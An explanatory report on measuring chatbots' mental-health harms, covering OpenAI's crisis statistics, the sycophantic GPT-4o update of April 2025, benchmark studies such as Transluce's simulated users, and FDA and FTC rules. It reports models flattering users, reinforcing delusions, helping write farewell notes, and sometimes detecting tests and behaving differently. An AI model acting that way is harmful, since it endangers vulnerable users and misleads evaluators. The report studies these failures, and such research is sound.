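These shares are small, but ChatGPT has so many users that 0.15% was more than a million people a week. OpenAI published only the weekly figure, so the yearly share is much less certain. It must be between 0.15%, if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, and almost 8%, if they were different people each week.

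False alarms add to the uncertainty. OpenAI says its system has to flag some harmless conversations to catch a useful share of such rare ones. Suppose that 0.05% of users really had signs of psychosis or mania, and that the system caught 80% of them but also wrongly flagged 0.03% of other users. It would flag about 0.07% of all users, which matches OpenAI's estimate, but more than 40% of those flagged would be false alarms. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

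The claimed fall of 65% to 80% in undesired replies is also hard to interpret because the announcement doesn't give the rate in real use before the update. A fall of 65% could mean that undesired replies went from 20% to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%. The measured improvement also varied. For emotional reliance, undesired replies fell by about 80% in real use, by 94% in the automated test (from 50% of replies to 3%) and by 42% in the clinicians' ratings. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o rather than with the August version of GPT-5, which may explain part of the gap. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for its tests, so the failure rates in those tests don't apply to ordinary use.

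The clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. If they had judged half of the replies desirable, they would have agreed on about 50% by chance, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If one verdict was much more common than the other, kappa would be lower. This level of agreement is enough to show that one model is clearly better than another, but not to settle whether a particular reply was right, since a second clinician would have disagreed about one time in four.

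None of the figures in the table counts people who came to harm. The shares of users and messages measure how often ChatGPT deals with people who seem to be in serious trouble. Many of those people would have been just as unwell without it, and some may have felt better after the conversation. The falls in undesired replies are evidence about the model's behaviour. To estimate harm, OpenAI would also need to know how often a bad reply leaves someone worse off than a good one would have.

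OpenAI knows how many people use ChatGPT but not which of them later went into hospital. The FDA has nearly the opposite problem, since it receives reports of deaths and hospital stays but doesn't know how many people took the drug. OpenAI's publication was still an advance, because it let other researchers see how many users might be at risk and plan studies of a suitable size.

Even a perfect count of undesired replies would miss some harm. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, points out that people can deteriorate even when nothing the chatbot writes is overtly unsafe. They may use it compulsively, lose sleep or withdraw from friends. A reply that follows the rules may also do harm. Morrin compares a chatbot that abruptly refuses to discuss suicide to a therapist who walks out when the conversation becomes difficult. Ending psychotherapy too early is associated with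 worse outcomes, but this doesn't prove that a chatbot's refusal has the same effect.

### What researchers know about harm from chatbots

Researchers have written a great deal about the harm that chatbots might do, but they have measured little of it. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, found 119 papers on the subject and sorted them by topic and type of evidence. The review lists 22 types of harm, all drawn from the 32 papers that discuss harm in general without collecting any data. They range from suicide and psychosis to the distress of losing a chatbot companion when its maker shuts it down, and some appear in only one paper. The list therefore shows what experts worry about, but how often any of these harms occurs remains unknown.

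The evidence is uneven across the other 87 papers.

| Topic | Papers | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Using chatbots for mental health support | 29 | 18 tests of replies to written cases or test messages |
| Relying on chatbots for thinking | 15 | Surveys, interviews and three experiments |
| Emotional dependence | 36 | 19 surveys at a single point in time |
| Delusions and psychosis | 7 | Six papers of theory and one benchmark |

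In a few experiments, people who let a chatbot do their thinking did worse on later tasks. Diel and colleagues find the strongest support for this harm, though it has little to do with wellbeing. The evidence is weakest for psychosis, the harm that has probably alarmed the public most. Only two of the 29 papers on mental health support studied patients talking to a chatbot. The team looked only for papers about harm, so the review can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

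Hudon notes that most accounts of psychosis and suicide linked to chatbots have come from journalists. Hospital records are another source. PsyPost describes a study in which the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and his team searched clinicians' notes and identified 38 patients whose use of chatbots might have harmed them. In 11 of them, delusions had become worse. In six, the chatbot seemed to have worsened suicidal thoughts, or the patient had asked it about ways to injure themselves.

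These cases are better documented than most news stories because a clinician had examined each patient. But a clinician can record chatbot use only if the patient mentions it or the clinician asks, so chatbots may have affected more patients than the 38 recorded, and probably did. Some of the 38 may also have deteriorated anyway. The notes can't show how many other patients used chatbots without trouble or benefited from them.

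Several researchers want to replace such searches with routine monitoring. *Digital Adverse Events* proposes classifying each event by type of symptom, suspected mechanism, severity, the user's vulnerability and the system's features, without assuming that the system caused it. A shared classification would at least let hospitals count the same type of event in the same way.

Morrin's proposal is the most practical. Clinicians would submit a short report whenever they suspected that a chatbot had contributed to a patient's illness. Researchers would then ask the patient to donate their chat transcripts, and would link these to later events in the patient's health records, such as hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm. Both the transcripts and the records are highly sensitive, so Morrin wants researchers to remove identifying details and work only on secure systems.

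Transcripts would be much better evidence than the usual drug report, which seldom proves that the patient took the drug. They show exactly what the chatbot wrote, when it wrote it and how long the user stayed. But Morrin, a psychiatrist, cautions that no one can reliably judge a person's mental state from a transcript. Two people in very different states may write much the same words, and sometimes the patients at highest risk say the least. So Morrin also wants researchers to ask people after a conversation how certain they are of their beliefs, whether they would still consider evidence against those beliefs and how strongly they want to keep talking to the chatbot. Researchers would also find out how they slept that night.

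Morrin hopes that this monitoring will move the debate "from anecdotes to denominators and effect sizes". Reports of suspected cases can't do that alone, since they leave out everyone who used a chatbot and stayed well. Clinics would have to ask all their patients about chatbot use, including those with no sign of harm, and compare what happened to users and non-users.

### Judging cause when distressed people seek out chatbots

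That comparison would still be unfair, because people in distress are more likely to turn to a chatbot for support. Epidemiologists have long faced the same problem with medicines and call it confounding by indication. Hammad and colleagues give the example of antidepressants. Doctors are more likely to prescribe them to people with severe depression, who are also more likely to have suicidal thoughts, so the drugs can seem to cause suicidal thoughts even if they don't.

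The same problem can undermine a check that drug-safety specialists often make, which *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* describes. They compare the number of cases among a drug's users with the number expected from the usual rate. Suppose one person in 10,000 usually dies by suicide each year, and 150 of a chatbot's million users do. The usual rate would give 100 deaths, and chance would almost never produce 50 more. But if the users were already 1.5 times as likely as other people to die by suicide before they started using the chatbot, 150 is the expected number.

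Under-reporting can bias the result in the opposite direction. If the company learned of only 6% of those 150 deaths, it would count nine and might conclude that its product protected people. *Aspects to consider* recommends repeating the calculation with up to ten times the recorded number of cases. Here, that would give 90 deaths, which is still fewer than expected.

Diel and colleagues describe a study that measured mental health and dependence on chatbots in 3,843 adolescents at two different times. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. This supports the view that troubled people seek out chatbots, though it doesn't rule out serious harm to a small number of them.

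A large difference in risk would be harder to attribute to something other than the chatbot. Hammad's team notes that unmeasured differences between users and non-users are an especially plausible explanation for small effects. If chatbot users had ten times the suicide rate of other people with equally severe depression, researchers would have good reason to suspect the chatbot, but if the rate were only 1.2 times as high, something they hadn't measured could easily be the cause.

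Morrin recounts that a sixteen-year-old boy in California died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT, which allegedly gave him practical help towards the end. A transcript confirming what the chatbot wrote would be enough to condemn its behaviour, but it wouldn't establish whether the boy would have lived if he had used a different chatbot or none. Researchers can't work that out for one person even from reliable statistics. If a chatbot raised the number of suicides among its users from 100 to 150, it would be responsible for 50 deaths, but researchers might have no way of identifying which deaths it had caused.

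Transcripts can still help in some cases by showing whether a delusion appeared in the user's first message, before the chatbot could have encouraged it, or emerged after weeks in which the chatbot praised every new idea. As Torous and Cipriani point out, many of the people in the reported cases of psychosis probably had a pre-existing risk, though nobody yet knows whether they did. Health records from before the first conversation could help to settle this. An existing risk would not rule out harm from the chatbot, because a product may be dangerous mainly to people who are already vulnerable.

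Only random assignment would remove the difference between people who choose a chatbot and people who don't. Morrin suggests supervised experiments that compare chatbot settings, such as how much the chatbot flatters users or how it ends a worrying conversation. These experiments could measure early signs of trouble, such as growing certainty or lost sleep, but they would be far too small to show an effect on suicides.

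Companies could run much larger comparisons when they release a new model gradually. If they randomly chose which users got it first, and enough users agreed to share their health records, researchers could compare the two groups without worrying about who had sought out the chatbot. Detecting a rise in suicides from 1 to 1.5 in 10,000 a year would still take about 800,000 consenting users per group if the groups kept different models for a year, and more than nine million per group if the release took only a month. Studies of psychiatric admissions or emergency visits would need far fewer people because these events are more common.

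## Models that change between the test and the use

Keeping two groups on different models for a year would be difficult, because companies seldom leave a chatbot unchanged for that long. A trial result is useful to later patients only if they receive what the participants received. This is rarely in doubt with drugs, since a streptomycin molecule is the same now as in 1948. A chatbot can keep its name while almost everything behind it changes. Its maker may replace the model, edit the system prompt (the hidden instructions the model receives before a conversation), let the model remember earlier conversations, or add a filter that blocks certain replies. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, a law firm's summary of an FDA paper, adds changes to how the system looks up information and to the screen that users see. Any of these can alter the replies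 users get, and they may have no way of noticing.

### An update that passed its tests

The best-documented change of this kind is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. In a short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback from users. On 2 May it published a far more detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which also describes a disagreement inside the company before the release.

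OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. To shape how a model responds, the company has it write replies to sample messages, rates them with several reward signals, and trains it to write more like the highly rated ones. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and people often approve of replies that agree with them. The update also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

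The new version then went through the usual checks.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly misuse by malicious people, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that blocked the release |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model came across in conversation | Some testers found it slightly off |
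| A/B test on a small number of users | Thumbs up or down, preferences between replies, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. The experts who tested the model by hand did not explicitly mention it either, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. A few people had a bad feeling about the update despite its good scores. OpenAI released it anyway, mainly because the users who had tried it liked it.

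OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

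OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its checks, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a version first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI did not say how much sycophancy would block a release, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it is keeping its promise.

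A trial might not have prevented the mistake. OpenAI's A/B test was in effect already a trial, and the new version did well in it. The problem was that the test measured whether people liked the replies. Ibrahim's team later found that users preferred a sycophantic model even though it left them slightly less satisfied with their social lives. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, OpenAI would have needed to follow about 400 people per group for three weeks and think to ask about their social lives. Even then, it would probably have missed the rare user whose delusion the model encouraged. A few hundred test conversations in which the user was plainly wrong could have revealed the sycophancy in an afternoon.

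### The same name, a different model

Users noticed the April update within days, but other changes attract less attention. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues found one by repeating an earlier test in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). A language model played a user caught up in conspiracy theories, mania or pseudoscience for 20 turns. An automated judge recorded GPT-5's good behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and its bad behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. The team ran 14 of these conversations in early October 2025 and compared them with another researcher's mid-August results from the same 14 opening messages.

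In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed. The model's name in OpenAI's system was "gpt-5-chat-latest" both times, though "latest" suggests that the model behind the name may change. Fourteen conversations is a small sample, and two teams may run the same test slightly differently. But GPT-4o's results barely changed between the two dates, so a difference in method is an unlikely explanation.

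A safety benchmark score should be reported with the date of the test, and somebody has to keep repeating the test, because a company can change the product the next day. Kirgis and colleagues conclude from this that benchmarking models for safety is "practically for naught", but that goes too far, since a benchmark revealed the change.

The team also found that testers and users may get different versions of a model on the same day. Researchers usually send their test messages through an API, an interface for software developers, which lets them automate the work. The public uses an app, where the company may have added instructions and filters. To test the app, research assistants copied every message into ChatGPT by hand. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in the app, and in the app it referred users to help 40 times as often. With GPT-5 the gap was smaller,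 and the app did worse. So researchers can't correct API scores by assuming that the app is always safer.

### The same simulated users for 77 models

Transluce also compared apps with APIs in its August 2026 evaluation, using special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The apps showed banners with crisis resources but were not otherwise generally safer. This fits what Kirgis's team found for GPT-5 but not what it found for GPT-4o. The two studies need not conflict, because the companies had by then removed the older generation of models from their apps, so Transluce could test those models only through the API.

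Transluce ran the evaluation mainly to compare models over time. It created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many designed as difficult cases, and had them talk to 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. This produced more than 50,000 conversations, or about four for each pairing of user and model. Automated judges then looked for 14 kinds of behaviour, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Seven of these have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the other seven are more exploratory.

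GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the relevant conversations, compared with 2% to 36% for the newest models. The newest models almost never endorsed suicide, but they would still help with a farewell note or a story about suicide when the details suggested that the user was writing about themselves. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same reply. For example, a model may urge someone to seek support and then write the farewell note, a reply that would get full marks under a rubric that only checked for the crisis number.

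No trial could have made this comparison. At 400 people per variant, it would have needed about 31,000 participants in crisis, and researchers in 2026 could not have recruited the users of 2024. Transluce could give an old model and a new one the same simulated users. But the result only describes how the models behaved, and nobody knows how many fewer people became deluded because the models improved. The percentages also describe deliberately hard cases rather than ordinary use.

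The evaluation also depended on companies whose models it ranked. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, which it used to make the simulated users more realistic. Outsiders could not have obtained this information without the companies and cannot check that the patterns were representative. Transluce handled this conflict of interest about as openly as it could, by publishing a template of its agreements with the companies and releasing the transcripts for others to mark again. Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently, which makes any benchmark score less reliable.

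### Agreeing on changes in advance

Medical device regulators have dealt with changing software for some time. Normally a maker needs new permission for each significant change. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) offers an alternative for devices that use AI. The maker submits a plan of future changes along with the device, and if the FDA accepts it, the maker can make those changes without asking again.

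Guerrieri (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, describes the three parts of a plan. The first lists the specific changes the maker intends. The second sets out how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and the third assesses their benefits and risks, individually and in combination. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the maker has to make a new submission if a change is not in the plan or fails the plan's criteria.

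Suppose the maker of a chatbot for depression wants to be able to replace its language model. Its plan might require any new model to ask about suicide in at least 98% of the test conversations where clinicians would ask, and to endorse a false belief in no more than 2%. A model that met both limits could go straight to patients. This would be a safeguard because the maker could not loosen the limits after seeing the results.

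Such a plan would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, even if ChatGPT had been a medical device. A plan written in 2024 would probably have contained the tests OpenAI was already using, and the update did well on those. The testers' unease would also not have counted under fixed criteria, unless the plan let testers block a release. OpenAI's later promise to act on such impressions covers more than a list of thresholds can, but it also depends more on the company's good faith.

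The scheme also suits generative chatbots badly because a plan is meant for specific, limited changes, while a new language model may change every reply at once. In November 2025, Guerrieri, who works at the FDA, listed the agency's open questions, including how specific a plan can be for such a technology and what limits to put on automatic updates. The agency had no precedent to consult. FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) notes that the agency had authorised more than 1,200 devices with AI, none of them for mental health.

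Many makers of therapy apps also do not control the model they use, because they rent it from a company such as OpenAI. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a discussion paper that the FDA published in August 2026, which raises this problem. The FDA paper changes no rules. One idea in it is to retest a changed device on the benchmarks it passed before approval. Another is a confidential file in which the developer of the underlying model could, among other things, commit to giving notice of updates.

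Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) goes further and recommends repeating the tests every night to catch unannounced changes. Nightly tests that included delusional users would almost certainly have caught the reversal in GPT-5. Innolitics also welcomes the FDA's question about accepting more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics has an interest in the answer, since it helps companies get devices approved and the exchange would save them money. Its argument is still fair, because a study before approval measures a single version that the maker may soon replace.

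Nightly benchmarks check only the model's replies, and the FDA's outside advisers seem to have recognized that this is not enough. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), they wanted monitoring after release to mirror the evidence gathered before it, and suggested collecting patients' reports of their symptoms. If symptoms suddenly worsened after an update, that would be a useful warning, but a gradual worsening would be hard to interpret without a control group.

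### Trials for a product that keeps changing

The same advisers asked for high-quality trials by independent researchers "over a substantial duration of time". Trials that long fit awkwardly with the pace of model updates, as the table shows.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's April 2025 update, from full release to the start of its withdrawal | 3 days |
| Average gap between major updates to GPT-4o | About 10 weeks |
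| Ibrahim's trial of sycophancy | 3 weeks |
| Therabot trial | 8 weeks |
| Trials in Yuan's meta-analysis | 1 to 16 weeks |
| Rosie trial, for each participant | 12 months |
| Oxford-led trial of medical advice, from running the study to publication | More than a year |

Most chatbot trials are short enough to fit between two major updates, but recruiting people, analysing their answers and publishing the results take much longer. The Rosie team published its results more than three years after its first participant joined. GPT-4o was in ChatGPT for little more than two years at most. If a year-long trial had started on the day it launched, the results would have been available for only the second half of that time, and OpenAI had by then updated the model several times.

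Medical researchers can save time with a platform trial, which keeps running while treatments enter and leave it. In 2020, investigators in the British RECOVERY trial of Covid-19 drugs dropped hydroxychloroquine when it proved useless and added other drugs as they became available, without setting up a new trial for each. A chatbot company could do the same with versions of its model. If it compared 400 people on each new version with 400 in a control group for four weeks, five updates a year would take 4,000 people, a small number for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

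The choice of control group would matter more than the numbers. If each new version only had to do about as well as the one before, wellbeing could slip a little at every update unnoticed. Detecting a single loss of 0.05 standard deviations would take about 6,400 people per group, but five such losses add up to 0.25, more than half of the average benefit for depression in Yuan's meta-analysis. The company would therefore need a lasting comparison group, such as people without the chatbot or people who stayed on an old version. It would also have to recruit new controls alongside each new version, because people's mood changes with the season and their use of other chatbots is growing.

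A bridging study looks like a cheaper answer. This is a small study that allows old trial results to count for a changed product or a new group of patients. For example, a drug company that changes a tablet's recipe usually gives the old and new tablets to a few dozen volunteers and measures how much of the drug reaches their blood, rather than repeating its trials. If the levels are close enough, regulators accept that the new tablet will work as well as the old one.

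Chatbots have no equivalent of the level in the blood. A benchmark score is the obvious candidate, but no one has shown that two models with the same score have the same effect on people. Without a surrogate that regulators can trust, the bridging study has to measure symptoms, and then it stops being small. For an 80% chance of success, a trial needs roughly

people per group = 16 / d²

where d is the difference, in standard deviations, that researchers want to detect or rule out. Suppose a chatbot had a benefit of 0.4 in its original trial, which needed 100 people per group. To show that a new version keeps at least half of that benefit, the maker must rule out a loss of 0.2. That takes 400 people per group, four times as many as the original trial.

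Kirk's trial of friendliness suggests a more promising way to apply trial results to new models. Her team tested a property, warmth, instead of a product, so a developer can score a new model's warmth and apply the results without running another trial. This assumes that warmth has the same effects in every model, which nobody has yet checked, and the trial covers only one property. But such results should stay useful for longer than a verdict on a single version of ChatGPT.

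The simplest solution would be to stop changing the product. The maker of a therapy app can often choose a dated version of a model and keep using it until the developer withdraws it, so that patients get exactly what the trial participants got. But the app also keeps the old model's faults. A maker that froze GPT-4o after a successful trial in early 2025 would still have valid evidence of benefit, even though the model reinforced delusions or mania in more than two thirds of the relevant conversations in Transluce's tests.

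## What the law requires as proof of a wellbeing or health claim

In the United States, what a company must prove about a chatbot depends largely on what it says the chatbot is for. A company that claims its chatbot treats depression normally needs evidence before selling it, while one that claims its chatbot helps people manage stress usually doesn't.

### How intended use turns software into a medical device

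American law defines a medical device by its purpose. The definition covers products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, according to FDA's policy document *General Wellness* (revised January 2026). In 2016 Congress excluded software for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle, as long as its purpose is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease.

The FDA also does not intend to check whether other low-risk products that make only general wellness claims are devices, or to enforce the rules for devices if they are. The table gives some of the document's examples.

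| Claim | General wellness claim? |
|---|---|
| Promotes relaxation or manages stress | Yes |
| Boosts self-esteem | Yes |
| Tracks sleep, work and exercise, which may help people live well with anxiety | Yes |
| Helps treat an anxiety disorder | No |
| Treats an eating disorder | No |

The third claim mentions anxiety but still qualifies because it follows a formula. A company may name a chronic condition if experts generally accept that a healthy habit helps with it, and if the company writes that the habit "may help to reduce the risk of" the condition or "may help living well with" it. The evidence has to concern the habit, so research showing that regular sleep helps people with anxiety would satisfy the policy even if nobody had checked whether the app's users slept more regularly. A company could probably use the formula for a chatbot that coaches people to keep regular hours, but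 would find it harder to use for one that mainly listens, because experts do not generally agree that talking to a chatbot is a healthy habit.

A product fails the FDA's test of low risk if it pierces the skin, is an implant, or involves a technology that could endanger people without specific controls. A chatbot passes the first two criteria. A model that encourages delusions could fail the third by endangering some users, but the FDA document's examples of risky products are all physical, such as sunlamps and lasers, and it doesn't mention chatbots.

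FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records a disagreement at a November 2025 public meeting over how to treat wellness products based on generative AI. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, the maker of Ash, urged the agency's advisers to affirm that such products can be low risk under the existing policy. Diana Zuckerman, president of the research group NCHR, replied in effect that the line between wellness tools and mental health devices is flawed, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Her objection is stronger for chatbots than for most wellness products, because a chatbot's replies depend on what the user tells it, while a product like an exercise bike works the same way whatever the user's mood.

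FDA states that a product can fall under the policy without any proof that it is safe or effective, so the policy gives customers no assurance of quality.

Device law usually doesn't cover general-purpose assistants because their makers don't present them as medical products. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reports that commercial chatbots are currently outside the FDA's remit. It also cites a study in which nearly a quarter of language-model users said they had used one for mental health.

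### What the FDA's advisers wanted from a therapy chatbot

A company that does claim to treat a disorder must supply evidence, and the amount depends on the risk. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists the three classes of device as low, moderate and high risk. At the November meeting, the FDA's Pamela Scott said the agency already requires well-controlled clinical trials as well as software testing for digital therapies that don't use AI and that patients use alongside ordinary care. Under that requirement, a benchmark score could not replace the trial.

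The FDA asked its advisers what to require of a therapy based on a language model, and gave them a hypothetical case. A patient with major depression has become tearful under stress and refuses therapy, but is willing to try software. A doctor prescribes a chatbot that mimics a human therapist, and the patient uses it alone at home.

The FDA asked its advisers whether alternatives such as benchmarking could demonstrate clinically meaningful benefits and risks. The agency's two summaries of the meeting do not record the advisers accepting any such alternative. The advisers asked for trials, and much of the existing evidence would not meet their conditions.

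The advisers thought that waitlists "may not be ideal" as control groups and wanted stronger ones. The psychiatrist John Torous, a member of the committee, raised the same concern with Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which had judged self-guided digital tools effective for people with untreated mild to moderate depression or anxiety. Pearson agreed and offered to share results sorted by type of control group. The advisers also wanted trials to exclude as few people as possible, whereas Kuta's trial of ChatMind excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment.

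They suggested endpoints beyond the PHQ-9, including how well patients function in daily life, what patients report, and how often the device misses a sign of danger. A benchmark could help measure missed signs of danger, because these concern the chatbot's behaviour. A trial of a few hundred people might include only five crises, and if the device missed one, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 70%.

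Another adviser, Dr Goodman, asked whether studies gave patients the PHQ-9 inside the chatbot or separately. Goodman was concerned about safety, since one of the nine questions is about suicidal thoughts. Pearson said practice varied. The method also affects how far to trust the scores, because people may report feeling better to a chatbot they like than they would on a plain form.

The advisers wanted makers to monitor a device after it goes on sale for declining performance, excessive use and gradual drift into untested uses. Clinicians and patients would need a clear way to report harm. Nicholas Jacobson of the Therabot team thought developers should do the continuous testing themselves while the FDA audited how they did it. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, warned against waiting until after approval to address changes in a model's behaviour, because he thought the FDA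 too often approves products first and looks for problems later. He also feared companies would use an authorisation to defend themselves against customers they had harmed.

The FDA then asked about bolder versions of the same device, and the advisers wanted more proof for each.

| Version of the device | What the advisers wanted |
|---|---|
| On prescription, for adults with diagnosed depression | Trials with a stronger comparator than a waitlist, and outcomes beyond the PHQ-9 |
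| Without a prescription, for people already diagnosed | Use in mild depression only, evidence as strong as for supervised use, and long-term safety data |
| Without a prescription, diagnosing and treating depression by itself | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, and extensive randomised trials |
| The same, for several conditions related to sadness | A very high standard of evidence, after years of further research |
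| On prescription, for patients aged 21 or under | Large controlled trials in that age group, involving child specialists |

Craven (2025) reports in *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* that panel members "seemed shocked" by the FDA's questions and were at times lost for words.

At the same meeting, Jacobson presented the Therabot trial, but Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said that no high-quality evidence showed that generative AI could deliver mental health treatment. Trainum was closer to the truth by the advisers' criteria, because the trial compared Therabot only with a waitlist.

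### Devices and drafts since the meeting

By autumn 2026 the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for a mental health condition. *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker published by an app company, found none among the 1,614 authorisations on the agency's list of AI devices as of 29 September. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorised a generative AI device of any kind.

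Some American patients can still receive therapy from an unauthorised AI product. FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* describes a programme in which selected makers may offer such devices through a new Medicare payment scheme while they collect data on patient outcomes. The FDA expects the makers to later use those data to apply for authorisation. Depression and anxiety are among the eligible conditions. MedTech Dive reports that the agency has admitted Limbic, whose AI voice agent delivers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone under a clinician's oversight, and SonderMind, whose app supplements therapy or medication. SonderMind's app is not for people with suicidal thoughts, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder.

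The FDA suggests that applicants supply reasons to expect a benefit, goals for patients' improvement, a statistical plan and regular reports of harm. Its list doesn't mention a control group. The pilot could reveal common harms and show whether patients keep using a product, but without a comparison it will provide weak evidence that the product works, because natural recovery alone might meet a goal such as "half of patients improve by 5 points". The agency may also waive its usual rules on informed consent and ethics review.

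Benchmarks have a larger role in the FDA's discussion paper of August 2026. As Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains, the agency is considering a two-stage process modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first take benchmarks of its clinical knowledge, safety and other abilities. Its maker would then seek "clinical confirmation", for which the paper lists several methods:

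- running the device on messages from past patients
- letting it work in the background of a clinic without anyone acting on its output
- having it talk to people who play patients from a script
- asking clinicians to judge its output
- following patients in a new study

The first four methods might be enough for software that drafts X-ray reports, because a radiologist can check a report against the image. For a therapy chatbot, only a new study would show whether patients got better. If the FDA accepted one of the other methods for therapy, a company could get a chatbot authorised without measuring its effect on anyone.

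FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it does not set out what evidence the agency expects. Covington sees no sign that the FDA intends a separate standard of evidence for generative AI, and notes that the paper leaves open which chatbots count as devices. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments. Formal rules may take years, as they did after a similar paper on AI devices in 2019. The FDA also lists guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices under the heading "under construction".

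### What advertisers have to prove

A wellness chatbot that isn't covered by medical device law must still comply with advertising law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, requires companies to have adequate support for every objective claim before they publish it. According to the FTC staff's *Health Products Compliance Guidance* (December 2022), which also covers health apps, claims about health benefits or safety generally need "competent and reliable scientific evidence". The FTC does not approve advertisements in advance, so a company may make an unsupported claim for years before anyone challenges it.

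Under the guidance, evidence of health benefits will generally have to come from "randomized, controlled human clinical testing", as quoted by LexBlog. Inside Privacy reports that the guidance sets no minimum number of trials, but that results should be both statistically significant and clinically meaningful. ChatMind's advantage of 2.67 points over no chatbot might not be clinically meaningful, since Kuta's own team cites 3.3 points as the smallest change that matters to a patient.

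Kelley Drye's *Misguided*, a law firm's critique, objects that the FTC is holding products that aren't drugs to the standard for drugs. The FTC's 1998 guidance was more flexible and accepted population studies if other evidence supported them. The objection is somewhat persuasive for vitamins, which researchers have studied in large populations for decades, but less so for chatbots, where observational studies can't easily separate cause from effect. The current guidance isn't legally binding, so a company could still argue in court that other evidence was good enough.

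The FTC does not appear to have ruled on whether "supports your wellbeing" is a health claim. The answer would probably depend on the rest of the advertisement, because the FTC judges every kind of health claim by what the intended audience would reasonably understand from the whole advertisement. If there are two reasonable interpretations, the company needs evidence for both. On its own, the phrase might be too vague to count as an objective claim. Beside a picture of a woman crying in bed and another of her laughing with friends, it would probably imply that the chatbot relieves depression. In its guidance, the FTC reaches a similar conclusion about an advertisement that says an ointment "maintains joint health and mobility" and shows an elderly woman first with a walker and then dancing.

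In another of its examples, an advertisement for infant formula includes a chart of colicky babies crying less over their first 12 weeks, as they do anyway. The FTC's staff think the chart implies that the formula reduced the crying. Falling depression scores among a chatbot's users, measured without a control group, are a common kind of evidence, and a company that advertised them would give customers the same false impression. The staff also think that pictures of doctors in white coats can imply clinical proof. Advertising the number of clinicians who helped develop a chatbot might have a similar effect.

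The FDA's wellness policy requires the words "may help" in a claim that mentions a disease, but the FTC's staff regard "may" and "helps" as inadequate qualifications. A company could therefore follow the FDA's wording exactly and still make a claim that the FTC considers misleading.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. A subpoena does not mean that the FTC has found a violation, and it is not clear that the inquiry extends to claims about wellbeing.

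State attorneys general, who enforce their states' consumer laws, have also put pressure on AI companies. In August 2025 the Texas attorney general opened an investigation into whether Meta and Character.AI had misleadingly marketed chatbots as mental health tools. In December 2025 about 40 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about sycophantic and delusional replies. They asked the companies to test for such replies before releasing a model, and to let independent auditors publish their findings without the company's approval.

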